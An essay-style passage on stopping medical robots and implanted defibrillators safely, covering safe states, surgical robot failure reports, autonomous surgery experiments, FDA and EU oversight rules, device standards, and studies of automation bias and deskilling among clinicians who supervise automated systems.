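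A patient who no longer wants to wear a wearable defibrillator can take off the vest without help, though the trial's deaths among people who weren't wearing theirs suggest that doing so is risky. A patient with an implanted defibrillator cannot take it out, and it usually has no button she can press to stop a shock. As she dies of cancer or heart failure, her heart may repeatedly enter rhythms that the device detects and treats. The shocks are painful if she is conscious, and her family may have to watch.

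A clinician can switch off the shocks painlessly by reprogramming the implant, usually without affecting its function as a pacemaker. In an emergency, taping a magnet over the implant suspends the shocks on most models until someone removes the magnet. Switching off the shocks does not stop the patient's heart, but the device will no longer interrupt a deadly rhythm if one occurs.

People disagree about whether switching off an implanted defibrillator is killing the patient or allowing her to die. The usual view in medical ethics is that the doctor is withdrawing a treatment, as when he turns off a ventilator at a patient's request, and that her disease causes the death. But he presses a button and she may die as a result, which looks like an action. Some people also find the usual view less convincing for a device that has been part of someone's body for ten years. Still, if a patient is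 entitled to refuse an implant, it is hard to see why she should lose the right to refuse its shocks once she has it. Switching off a pacemaker on which her heartbeat depends is more controversial, because death may follow within minutes.

In practice, the main problem has been that clinicians often don't ask whether the patient still wants the device on. Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with an implanted defibrillator for *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care*. The relatives recalled a discussion about switching it off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last few days of life. Eight patients had received a shock in their last minutes. The study is old and relies on relatives' memories, so current practice may be better. Still, it shows how a default can remain in force after the reasons for it no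 longer apply. A patient might accept an implant at 60 because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and still have the same setting at 78, though her wishes have changed.

Her silence over those 18 years doesn't mean she still consents. A clinic that checks her device's battery every few months could ask at the same visit whether she still wants the shocks, and ask again when her prognosis changes.

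## Stopping a robot safely when it is touching the patient

Safely stopping a robot that is holding a patient or has an instrument in her body is harder than switching off a defibrillator's shocks, because the position in which the robot stops may injure her. The emergency button on a factory robot usually cuts power to the motors. This protects workers because they can walk away from the stopped arm, but a patient often can't.

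Suppose a robot is guiding a needle into a man's liver when one of its sensors fails. The liver moves as he breathes, so if the robot holds the needle rigidly, his next breath may tear the tissue. A robotic clamp on an artery causes bleeding if it lets go, but if it holds on too long, the tissue beyond it gets no blood. If a feeding robot stops with a fork in a woman's mouth, she may cough or turn her head against the prongs. A patient whom a robot has lifted will fall if its motors go slack. The wearer of a walking exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the legs, may topple if it locks in mid-step, and her knees may give way if it goes slack.

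### Choosing a safe state

Medical robots usually have duplicate position sensors. If their readings disagree, the software cannot tell where the arm is, and the two common responses are to freeze or to go limp. In *State of the Art and Future Opportunities in MRI-Guided Robot-Assisted Surgery*, a review of robots that work inside MRI scanners, Su, Kwok and colleagues (2022) write that the choice depends heavily on the application and may differ between joints of the same robot. For example, an arm can lock in position but still let a person pull the instrument out by hand.

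The table applies this choice to several tasks. The responses in the last column are based on the mechanics of each task, not on trials comparing the responses.

| Task | If the robot freezes | If it goes limp | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in the liver | Breathing drags the tissue against the needle | The weight of the arm may push or bend the needle | Lock the arm, but let a doctor withdraw the needle by hand |
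| Clamp on an artery | Blood flow stays blocked | The artery may bleed | Keep the clamp closed and call the surgeon at once |
| Fork in the mouth | The patient cannot close her mouth | The arm may sag onto her teeth or jaw | Back out slowly along the path the fork took in |
| Patient in the air | She stays up, perhaps in pain | She falls | Hold her, then lower her onto the bed |
| Walking exoskeleton | She may topple | Her knees may give way | Finish the step, then support her while she stands or sits |

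An exoskeleton needs a fail-operational design, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, because neither freezing nor going limp is safe in mid-step. Handing control to a person is not a safe state on its own, since the robot must still do something until that person takes over.

Backing an instrument out of the body along its entry path requires working motors and reliable position sensors, so it suits faults elsewhere, such as a lost camera image. If the position sensors have failed, the robot could drive the instrument into tissue while trying to remove it. A grasper also has to open its jaws before it withdraws, or it will pull the tissue along.

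The robot also has to reach its safe state, and stay in it, during a power cut. Many motors turn freely without electricity, so an arm that should hold its position needs spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails. A robot that should lower a patient needs a battery or a mechanism that lets her down slowly under her own weight.

The right response to "stop" can change during a task. If the resident says it before the robot has touched her, the robot can stay still. Once it has rolled her halfway onto her side, freezing leaves her propped against the arm, and letting go could roll her off the bed. It should usually pause and then lower her gently onto her back. She has the right to stop the robot at any time, and moving her further could make it seem to ignore her, so it should explain beforehand how it will put her down if she stops it.

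### Limits that act before a stop

Designers can make emergency stops rarer and less dangerous by limiting what the robot can do in the first place. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Online 4D Ultrasound-Guided Robotic Tracking Enables 3D Ultrasound Localisation Microscopy*, describe a robot arm that moves an ultrasound probe to follow tissue as it shifts with breathing. They tested it on a block of gel, which motors moved over a range of 20 mm, about as far as breathing can shift a human liver. Its safety design has four levels:

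1. The main computer calculates each new probe position. It does not send the command if the position is more than 50 mm from the centre of the workspace in either sideways direction, or more than 5 mm from it in depth.
2. The robot's own control box enforces the same limits.
3. An emergency button cuts power to the arm's motors.
4. A remote-controlled socket cuts power to the whole robot.

The probe can therefore move within a box 100 mm wide, 100 mm long and 10 mm deep. A tight depth limit makes sense because moving deeper presses the probe into the body.

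A robot cannot stop instantly, so a limit on position works only together with a limit on speed. Yan's arm had a top speed of 50 mm per second and slowed down at 250 mm per second squared. From top speed, it would need 50² / (2 × 250) = 5 mm to stop, which equals the depth allowance on one side. In the experiment, the robot followed the gel only sideways, in movements too short to reach top speed. A robot that presses on a patient would have to move more slowly to use the same box. At 10 mm per second, it would stop within 0.2 mm.

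Delays in the control system add to this distance. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, measured them in the type of arm they later used to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The arm began to respond after 85 milliseconds and then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. At the speed limit of 50 mm per second, such an arm would trail its target by about 50 × (0.085 + 0.205) = 14.5 mm. If the software merely stopped sending new targets, the arm would still travel that far. A stop command therefore has to replace the target with the arm's current position or apply the brakes.

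The ultrasound robot's first two levels share a weakness because both use the same centre point. An operator sets this point with a button, and the software resets it at the start of each recording. If the point is misplaced, both levels enforce the same misplaced box. An independent monitor with its own sensor could catch this error if it measured the patient's position and could cut the power by itself.

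The four levels also limit position but not force. If a patient coughed and her abdomen rose towards the probe, the probe could press hard on her without leaving its permitted box. *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* (Qin, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes other ultrasound robots that use force sensors to prevent this. The review still lists failure recovery and verifiably safe autonomy among the main obstacles to using such robots in clinics.

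In surgery, the accuracy of a permitted workspace depends on registration, the step that matches the robot's coordinates to the patient's anatomy. An error of a few millimetres moves the boundary, which then protects the wrong tissue. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking the registration. One automatic check they cite failed in more than 6% of cases. In their own earlier experiment, people who inspected the alignment on a screen did better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

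Some actions need stricter checks because a later stop cannot undo them. Yee's robot could cut tissue with an electric current only when five conditions held: the software's request exceeded a threshold, the request came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and a separate operator interlock permitted the current. The jaws were closed in all 108 measurements during cutting, which shows that the check worked, though closed jaws may still be holding the wrong tissue.

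The robot also stopped if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body. The largest deviation while the software was in control was 0.84 mm. Every deviation above 5 mm that day happened while a person was steering, which is a good reason to apply such limits to human operators too.

### Failures in operating rooms

Most evidence on what goes wrong in real patients comes from robots that surgeons steer. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period. The table shows the main kinds of technical failure, some of which occurred together.

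| Failure | Reports | Filed as an injury | Filed as a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Instrument covers broke or electricity arced | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved unintentionally, did not work or went unrecognised | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| The system reported an error or entered a safety state | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| The video failed or became blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 |

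The 536 system errors are the best evidence on safety stops. The robot's safety mechanisms raise such an error when they detect a problem that the robot cannot correct by itself. Surgical teams restarted the system in 231 of these cases, switched to a technique without the robot in 330 and postponed the operation in 133, and some teams did more than one. System errors and video problems made up 7.4% of all reports but 59% of the switches to another technique.

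Only 24 of the 536 reports recorded an injury or death, and those 24 do not establish that the stop caused the harm. Continuing with a faulty robot might have been worse. A stop in the middle of an operation creates work and risk for the team, so a hospital needs a plan for finishing the operation without the robot.

The reports are a poor basis for calculating how often robots fail. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of them, and only 2% were voluntary. The malfunction rate calculated from the reports is 0.46% of procedures, but hospitals' own studies found an average of 3%. Staff errors are less likely to be reported than broken equipment. Reporting also rose sharply in 2013, after a manufacturer had changed its reporting practices and the press had questioned the safety of robotic surgery.

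A report of a death does not mean that the robot killed the patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012. In half, the death was attributed to the inherent risks of surgery or its complications, and almost a third contained too little information to identify a cause. Device malfunctions were more common in the injury reports, appearing in 254 of the 410 they read.

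In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) examined later reports to the FDA about hip-replacement robots and found 546 adverse events between 2017 and 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery. These robots do a different job, so the figures cannot show whether surgical robots became safer. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still calls the 2000–2013 analysis the most comprehensive data on adverse events. Hospitals therefore have little comparable evidence about robots that learn their movements from examples.

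### Failures while feeding

A feeding robot can make many harmless mistakes, such as missing the food or dropping it on the table. After these, it can try again. If it makes a mistake near the person's mouth, it should back away and then wait for the person to accept another attempt.

*Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that feeds people yoghurt. Either the user or the robot's anomaly detector, which looks for unusual sensor readings, could trigger corrective actions. The robot successfully fed five people without disabilities, and Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, operated it remotely to feed someone else. The newest anomaly detector recognised problems in recorded data better than earlier versions did, but that test didn't measure whether the robot would have withdrawn the spoon in time.

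Later trials provide more evidence about ordinary use than about recovery. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* reports tests on nine people without disabilities, long-term use by one of the researchers on himself during development, and a later trial with eight people with motor impairments. A trial of that size can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that occurs once in 2,700 spoonfuls would affect someone who takes 90 spoonfuls a day (30 at each of three meals) about once a month.

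### Recovering from mistakes during surgery

A surgical robot would need human help less often if it could correct its own mistakes. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SRT-H* on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. On all eight, their system completed one stage of gallbladder removal without human intervention, clipping and cutting the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset covering the same stage, divides it into 17 tasks.

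The system has two levels. The upper level processes the video and generates an instruction in ordinary language, either for the next task or for a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a marker that determines which type of instruction the lower level receives. The lower level turns that instruction into movements. To teach the system to recover, the researchers deliberately put the robot in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to continue.

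Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier overshooting its target and the gripper missing the gallbladder. In another video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the upper level redirects it to one. The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The article's title overstates how much of the operation the robot performed.

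Recovery matters more as a procedure gets longer. If a robot had a 95% chance of completing each of 17 tasks, it would complete all of them only 0.95¹⁷ = 42% of the time. If it could also put right nine out of ten failures, each task would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole sequence 92% of the time. (The 95% and the nine out of ten are invented.)

This only works for mistakes the robot notices before they do lasting damage. It can move a clip applier that is approaching the wrong tube, but it cannot rejoin a tube it has cut. The website describes the aim as recovering from small, non-critical mistakes.

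Eight successes are also too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed in 30% of operations would still have a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot also handled red dye that the researchers added to imitate blood. On Science Friday, Axel Krieger, one of the developers, called the experiments "eight consecutive pig surgeries", but they used no live pigs. He said that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always take over.

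Yee and colleagues then recorded a surgeon's instruments during 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, trained software on the recordings and let it operate on four other live rabbits. The software completed the appendectomy in three of them, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started with its joints in a bad position. A separate safety program stopped the arm before the software could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand. This operation counts as a failure of the robot, but the fail-safe worked as intended. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

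A surgeon had to tell the software which stage the operation had reached, because the software's own estimate agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The right correction depends on the stage, so this is a serious obstacle to independent recovery. In simulation, replacing the correct stage with an estimate from a program trained on demonstration videos cut successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

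The simulations also showed that developers cannot judge safety from recordings alone. As the researchers let the software adjust more of its image-processing network, its movements matched the recorded ones more closely, but the share of runs in which it strained the entry point too much rose from 6% to 69%. Counting these violations is not enough either, because a robot that does nothing commits none.

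*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* tested a system in which a veterinarian steered the instruments remotely. The table lists it alongside the two systems that moved by themselves.

| Experiment | Operated on | Who controlled the instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Software | Completed all eight without intervention |
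| Yee and colleagues, rehearsal | A dead rabbit | Software | No excessive strain on the entry point in about 18 minutes |
| Yee and colleagues, operation | Four live rabbits | Software, while a surgeon set the stage | Completed three; a safety stop ended the fourth |
| *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) | One live pig | A veterinarian | One stall of 3.7 minutes that required a software restart |

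None of these experiments involved a human patient.

### Handing control to a person

A safety stop can leave a surgeon with a difficult decision and little time. In one report that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, an electronic part failed during a robotic heart or chest operation and caused an error that a restart could not fix. The surgeon chose to continue with someone moving the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide holding the operating space open leaked out, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame a combination of causes, including inadequate training in handling such errors.

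According to Cho and colleagues, a surgeon who supervises a robot needs to understand the situation, judge quickly how well the system is working and have controls that respond at once. An error message should tell the surgeon what has failed, what each instrument is holding, what the robot is doing now and how long it can safely continue, rather than just give a code such as "System error 23". If a clamp is holding an artery closed, the screen should show that first.

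Handover time includes noticing the alarm, understanding it, reaching the controls and taking over. A surgeon at the console might need 15 seconds. In an MRI scanner, according to Su and colleagues, the patient may lie 75 to 90 cm from the opening of a tube 60 to 70 cm wide. Staff may have to slide the patient out before they can reach the needle, so the robot has to either let go of the needle or move with the patient.

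The team also has to allow for a failed first attempt. Suppose a clamp can safely stay on an artery for ten minutes, a restart takes four and switching to open surgery takes eight. If the team waits for the restart to fail before preparing for open surgery, it will need 12 minutes, so it should start the restart and the preparation at the same time. These times are invented, but four minutes is realistic for a restart because the stall in the pig experiment lasted almost that long.

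Until someone takes over, the robot should stay in its safe state and start no new step. It should keep control until the person confirms that she has it, because otherwise each could be relying on the other to be in control. The controls must also start from the instrument's actual position. If they start from the position of the surgeon's hands, the instrument may jump when she takes hold of the controls.

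*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) studies a robot that manages the thread while a surgeon sews. The surgeon may be holding an instrument in each hand when the robot goes wrong, so she needs a pedal or a spoken command to stop it. According to The Robot Report, SRT-H accepts spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". Such a correction can avoid a full handover if the mistake is small and the surgeon has time to speak.

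A robot that asks for help earlier gives the surgeon more time to respond. Cho and colleagues describe a control method for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, a surgical robot for soft tissue, that shifts work between the robot and the operator according to the system's confidence. The method took up less of the operator's time than full manual control. But it helps only if confidence falls before the robot makes a mistake, and if the robot's registration is wrong, its confidence may stay high until it cuts.

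Handing control from a person to the robot also needs checks. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon compared the starting state with the range seen in the demonstrations. All six measurements were within range in one of the three completed operations. Only four were within range in each of the other two, but the surgeon still let the robot proceed. The designer should decide in advance whether a value outside the range only triggers a warning or prevents the robot from starting.

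In a nursing home at night, a handover may take minutes because the nurse may be on another floor. If the robot develops a fault while turning a resident onto her side, it should call the nurse immediately and, if its motors and sensors still work, lower the resident onto the mattress rather than hold her halfway over until the nurse arrives.

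## What regulators require of human oversight, and how well it works

Regulators, like the nursing home, rely on a qualified person to watch the machine, notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with software that gives advice, and found that they often do it poorly.

### The United States at the end of 2026

In September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit before selling them. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers subjects including signal delays, control of the instruments' motion, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc, the draft applies to robots under a qualified practitioner's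 direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon steers from outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them.

The boundary between supervised and autonomous operation is hard to draw. A robot that sews a row of stitches while the surgeon watches is supervised, but it is also acting by itself. The FDA put terminology on the agenda of a workshop about autonomous and remotely operated devices, scheduled for 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invited patients, manufacturers and clinicians to describe their experience. The workshop was meant to inform the agency and cannot set requirements.

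The draft also does not cover robots that feed people or turn them in bed, because they are not surgical. Separate guidance from 2023 covers insulin pumps and other closed-loop devices.

If an autonomous robot is a medical device, it must pass the FDA's ordinary review even when the agency has no guidance specific to it, and its autonomy may make that review stricter. In a set of slides titled *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns manufacturers that adding autonomy can change a device's risk class. A moderate-risk device usually needs to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a high-risk device needs its own evidence that it is safe and effective.

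Agler also lists ways in which human supervision can fail. A machine may complete a wrong action before anyone can override it. Clinicians may defer to the machine even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right. A person with little to do may lose track of the patient's condition. Most of the suggested mitigations are tests, such as animal studies and trials with intended users. Tests can show, for example, that surgeons press the stop button too late, but the robot must then be redesigned to make patients safer.

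### Ranking machines by risk

The FDA published a more ambitious document in August, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text or other output in response to open-ended requests, as a chatbot does. The document is a nonbinding discussion paper with questions for the public.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices ranks each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. The independence scale runs from only providing information, to giving advice that pushes the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without supervision. The examples in the table come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account.

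| What the software does | Milder consequences if wrong | Graver consequences if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Forceful advice still counts as forceful if the software adds "talk to your doctor". Needless escalation also counts as a harm, so software cannot earn a good score by sending everyone to the emergency department. For systems that plan and carry out several steps, the FDA is considering tests of whether they stop at human checkpoints before irreversible actions. It may also place functions that patients use directly in a higher risk category, because patients may lack the expertise to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA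 Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not explained how the ranking corresponds to its existing risk classes or how much evidence each position would require. The firm expected formal policy to take months or years. In October, the FDA listed draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on surgical robots among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

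The ranking is a sensible way to decide how much testing a device needs, but it measures the consequences of incorrect output. A machine can be medically correct and still act against the patient's wishes. If the robot correctly calculates that the resident's skin needs relief and turns her after she has refused, her refusal doesn't affect the rating on either scale.

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is more specific about the person overseeing the system. Manufacturers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires whoever uses the system, such as a hospital,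 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The phrase "in a safe state" is an improvement on requiring only an off switch, because a robot holding a patient in the air has to do more than lose power. The designer still has to work out what that state is for each moment of the task.

A medical tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent "notified body" has to assess it before sale, as Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains. The duties for high-risk tools were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

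They may change again before then. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted to remove requirements that the AI Act and the law on medical devices both impose. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the committee also wants the European Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices and hospitals to have rules on human oversight of the high-risk ones. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning deserves an answer. Rules for hospitals cannot replace rules for manufacturers, because hospital supervision cannot make up for a robot that has no good way to stop. The committee's position is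 not yet law, and its effect would depend largely on whether the tailored rules repeat what Article 14 requires of designers.

### Technical standards

Manufacturers usually show that a device is safe by following international standards. The most general is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and then judges whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. Under the standard, the manufacturer sets the limit for acceptable risk. It may still accept a residual risk above that limit if reducing the risk further is not practicable and the medical benefits outweigh it.

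ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce risk, with safe design first, then protective measures such as guards and alarms, and finally information and training for users. A force limit that makes it impossible for a robot to crush a shoulder is safe design. A line in the manual telling the nurse to check the robot's grip is information for users, the weakest kind of protection. Much of what regulators call human oversight is closer to information for users than to safe design.

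| Rule or standard | Stopping and override | Residual risk | Patient who cannot state a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | People can reverse the output and halt the system in a safe state | Oversight must reduce risks that remain after other measures | Not addressed |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | No particular stop; it depends on the hazards | Manufacturer sets the limit and weighs benefits | Not addressed |
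| IEC 80601-2-77 (surgical robots) | Builds on a general standard under which an emergency stop must not create a new hazard | Follows ISO 14971 | Not addressed |
| ISO 13482 (personal care robots) | Emergency and protective stops | Designers reduce risks and inform users of the rest | Not addressed |

ISO 13482 treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard even if no part has failed. It looks like the natural standard for the robot in the nursing home, but its 2014 edition excludes robots that are medical devices, and a robot sold to prevent pressure sores could well be one. Nearly identical robots might therefore fall under different standards depending on whether the manufacturer advertises comfort or treatment.

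The gap in the last column comes from the definition of harm as well as from a missing clause. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Turning the resident against her will, gently and without injury, is not obviously a harm by that definition, so a manufacturer can complete the whole procedure without considering it. Manufacturers can and should add "acts on a patient who has refused or cannot answer" to their lists of hazards. The law on capacity and consent still applies, but it binds the people who provide care and was not written as a specification for engineers.

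### Whether approvers catch errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well specialists catch a machine's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

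| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. If a robot proposed 1,000 actions, 20 of them mistaken, a supervisor who caught errors at these rates would stop 4 to 9 of the mistakes and miss the other 11 to 16.

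The experiment paired every image with a suggestion, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The ratings also involve some judgement, and a radiologist who rejected a "correct" suggestion was not always careless.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group got advice without errors. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

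Physicians given reliable advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups scored equally on the other half, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a drop of about 23 points in the cases where the advice was wrong. The trial was small and used written cases, so the physicians had no patient who might have contradicted the computer's advice.

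Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice from a machine. Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that might interact with another or that the patient is allergic to. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% appropriate.

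A hospital can therefore learn little from an override rate alone, because about half of these overrides were good decisions. In the other half, roughly a quarter of all alerts, clinicians should probably have followed the warning.

Accepting a computer's wrong suggestion and dismissing its correct warning can have the same cause, because a busy clinician does whatever lets the work continue. When a robot asks for approval, this habit makes the clinician more likely to give it, whether or not the robot's plan is sound.

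### Loss of skill

Supervisors may also become worse at a task because the machine usually does it for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves the operator to take over when things go wrong, which requires the most skill, but removes the daily practice that maintains that skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into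 cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This is an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be enough to lose a habit, such as searching the edges of the picture when no coloured box appears there. The result is a good reason to measure skill before and after a hospital introduces automation, but it is too weak to show how fast surgeons would lose their skills.

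### From advice to physical action

These studies concern systems that give advice, and hardly any comparable evidence exists for machines that touch patients. How well the findings apply to such machines depends on what the supervisor has to do.

Approving a plan before the robot moves is very similar to reading a mammogram with a suggested answer. A surgeon reviewing a proposed needle path sees a finished plan on a screen and has a reason to accept it, so the results on automation bias probably apply here with little change. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, people who checked a surgical robot's alignment with the patient's anatomy did better than chance but were not reliable, which is consistent with this.

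Supervising a robot as it moves differs from reviewing an AI's advice. Some errors are easier to see, since a clamp closing on the wrong tube is more obvious than a wrong number, and the patient may cry out. But the supervisor has far less time. Doctors can correct most bad advice before anyone follows it, whereas a robot may injure the patient before anyone can stop it. The robot that operated on rabbits had a speed limit of 50 mm per second, so at full speed its instrument would travel 50 mm if a person took one second to notice an error and react.

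The supervisor of a good robot will also see very few errors, which makes them harder to spot. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor who has watched a robot turn residents safely 500 times is in a similar position to the volunteers who rarely saw a target.

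Loss of skill also matters more for physical tasks. A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps can still look at the software's markings, but a surgeon who takes over from a failed robot has to operate by hand immediately, when the operation has already gone wrong. Hospitals could require surgeons to keep doing a certain number of procedures manually, though patients may reasonably ask why they should have manual surgery if the robot does it better.

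### Fewer, better-placed approvals

If approvals fail because people see too many of them, removing the unimportant ones should help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of drug-interaction warnings. One hospital displayed them all the same way. The other sorted them into three levels of severity. The mildest warnings only gave information, the middle ones required a reason to continue, and the most severe blocked the order until the doctor changed it.

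Clinicians accepted 29% of the interruptive warnings at the hospital that sorted them and 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%. The 100% shows that a block works, but it is no evidence of better judgement, because the software gave doctors no way to proceed. The difference at the middle level, also 29% against 10%, is better evidence that sorting warnings makes doctors take them more seriously, though the hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

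A block in a treatment device can stop an action that is justified. A doctor sometimes has a good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact, and a surgeon sometimes has to cut where the software forbids it. Designers should therefore reserve blocks for actions that are almost never right and let staff override them in an emergency. The software should record each override.

It is best for a robot to ask for approval just before actions that stopping would not do much to undo, such as first touching the patient or cutting. Suppose a nurse can spare ten minutes a night for the robot's requests. Sixty requests would leave her ten seconds for each, while five would leave her two minutes for each, which is long enough to walk to the bed and look at the patient. The main reason to ask a nurse is that at the bedside she can see things the robot never measured.

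### Showing uncertainty

Another remedy is to show the supervisor the system's confidence or an explanation of its conclusion, but the evidence for this is disappointing. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), volunteers predicted people's incomes with help from a computer. When they saw the computer's confidence, they followed its predictions more readily when confidence was higher, as they should. Their final decisions did not become more accurate, apparently because they had little knowledge that the computer lacked.

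Clinicians usually know more about their task than those volunteers did about theirs, so confidence figures might help them more. But the figures have to be well founded. If the machine displays 99% confidence in a wrong plan, the surgeon will be more likely to approve it.

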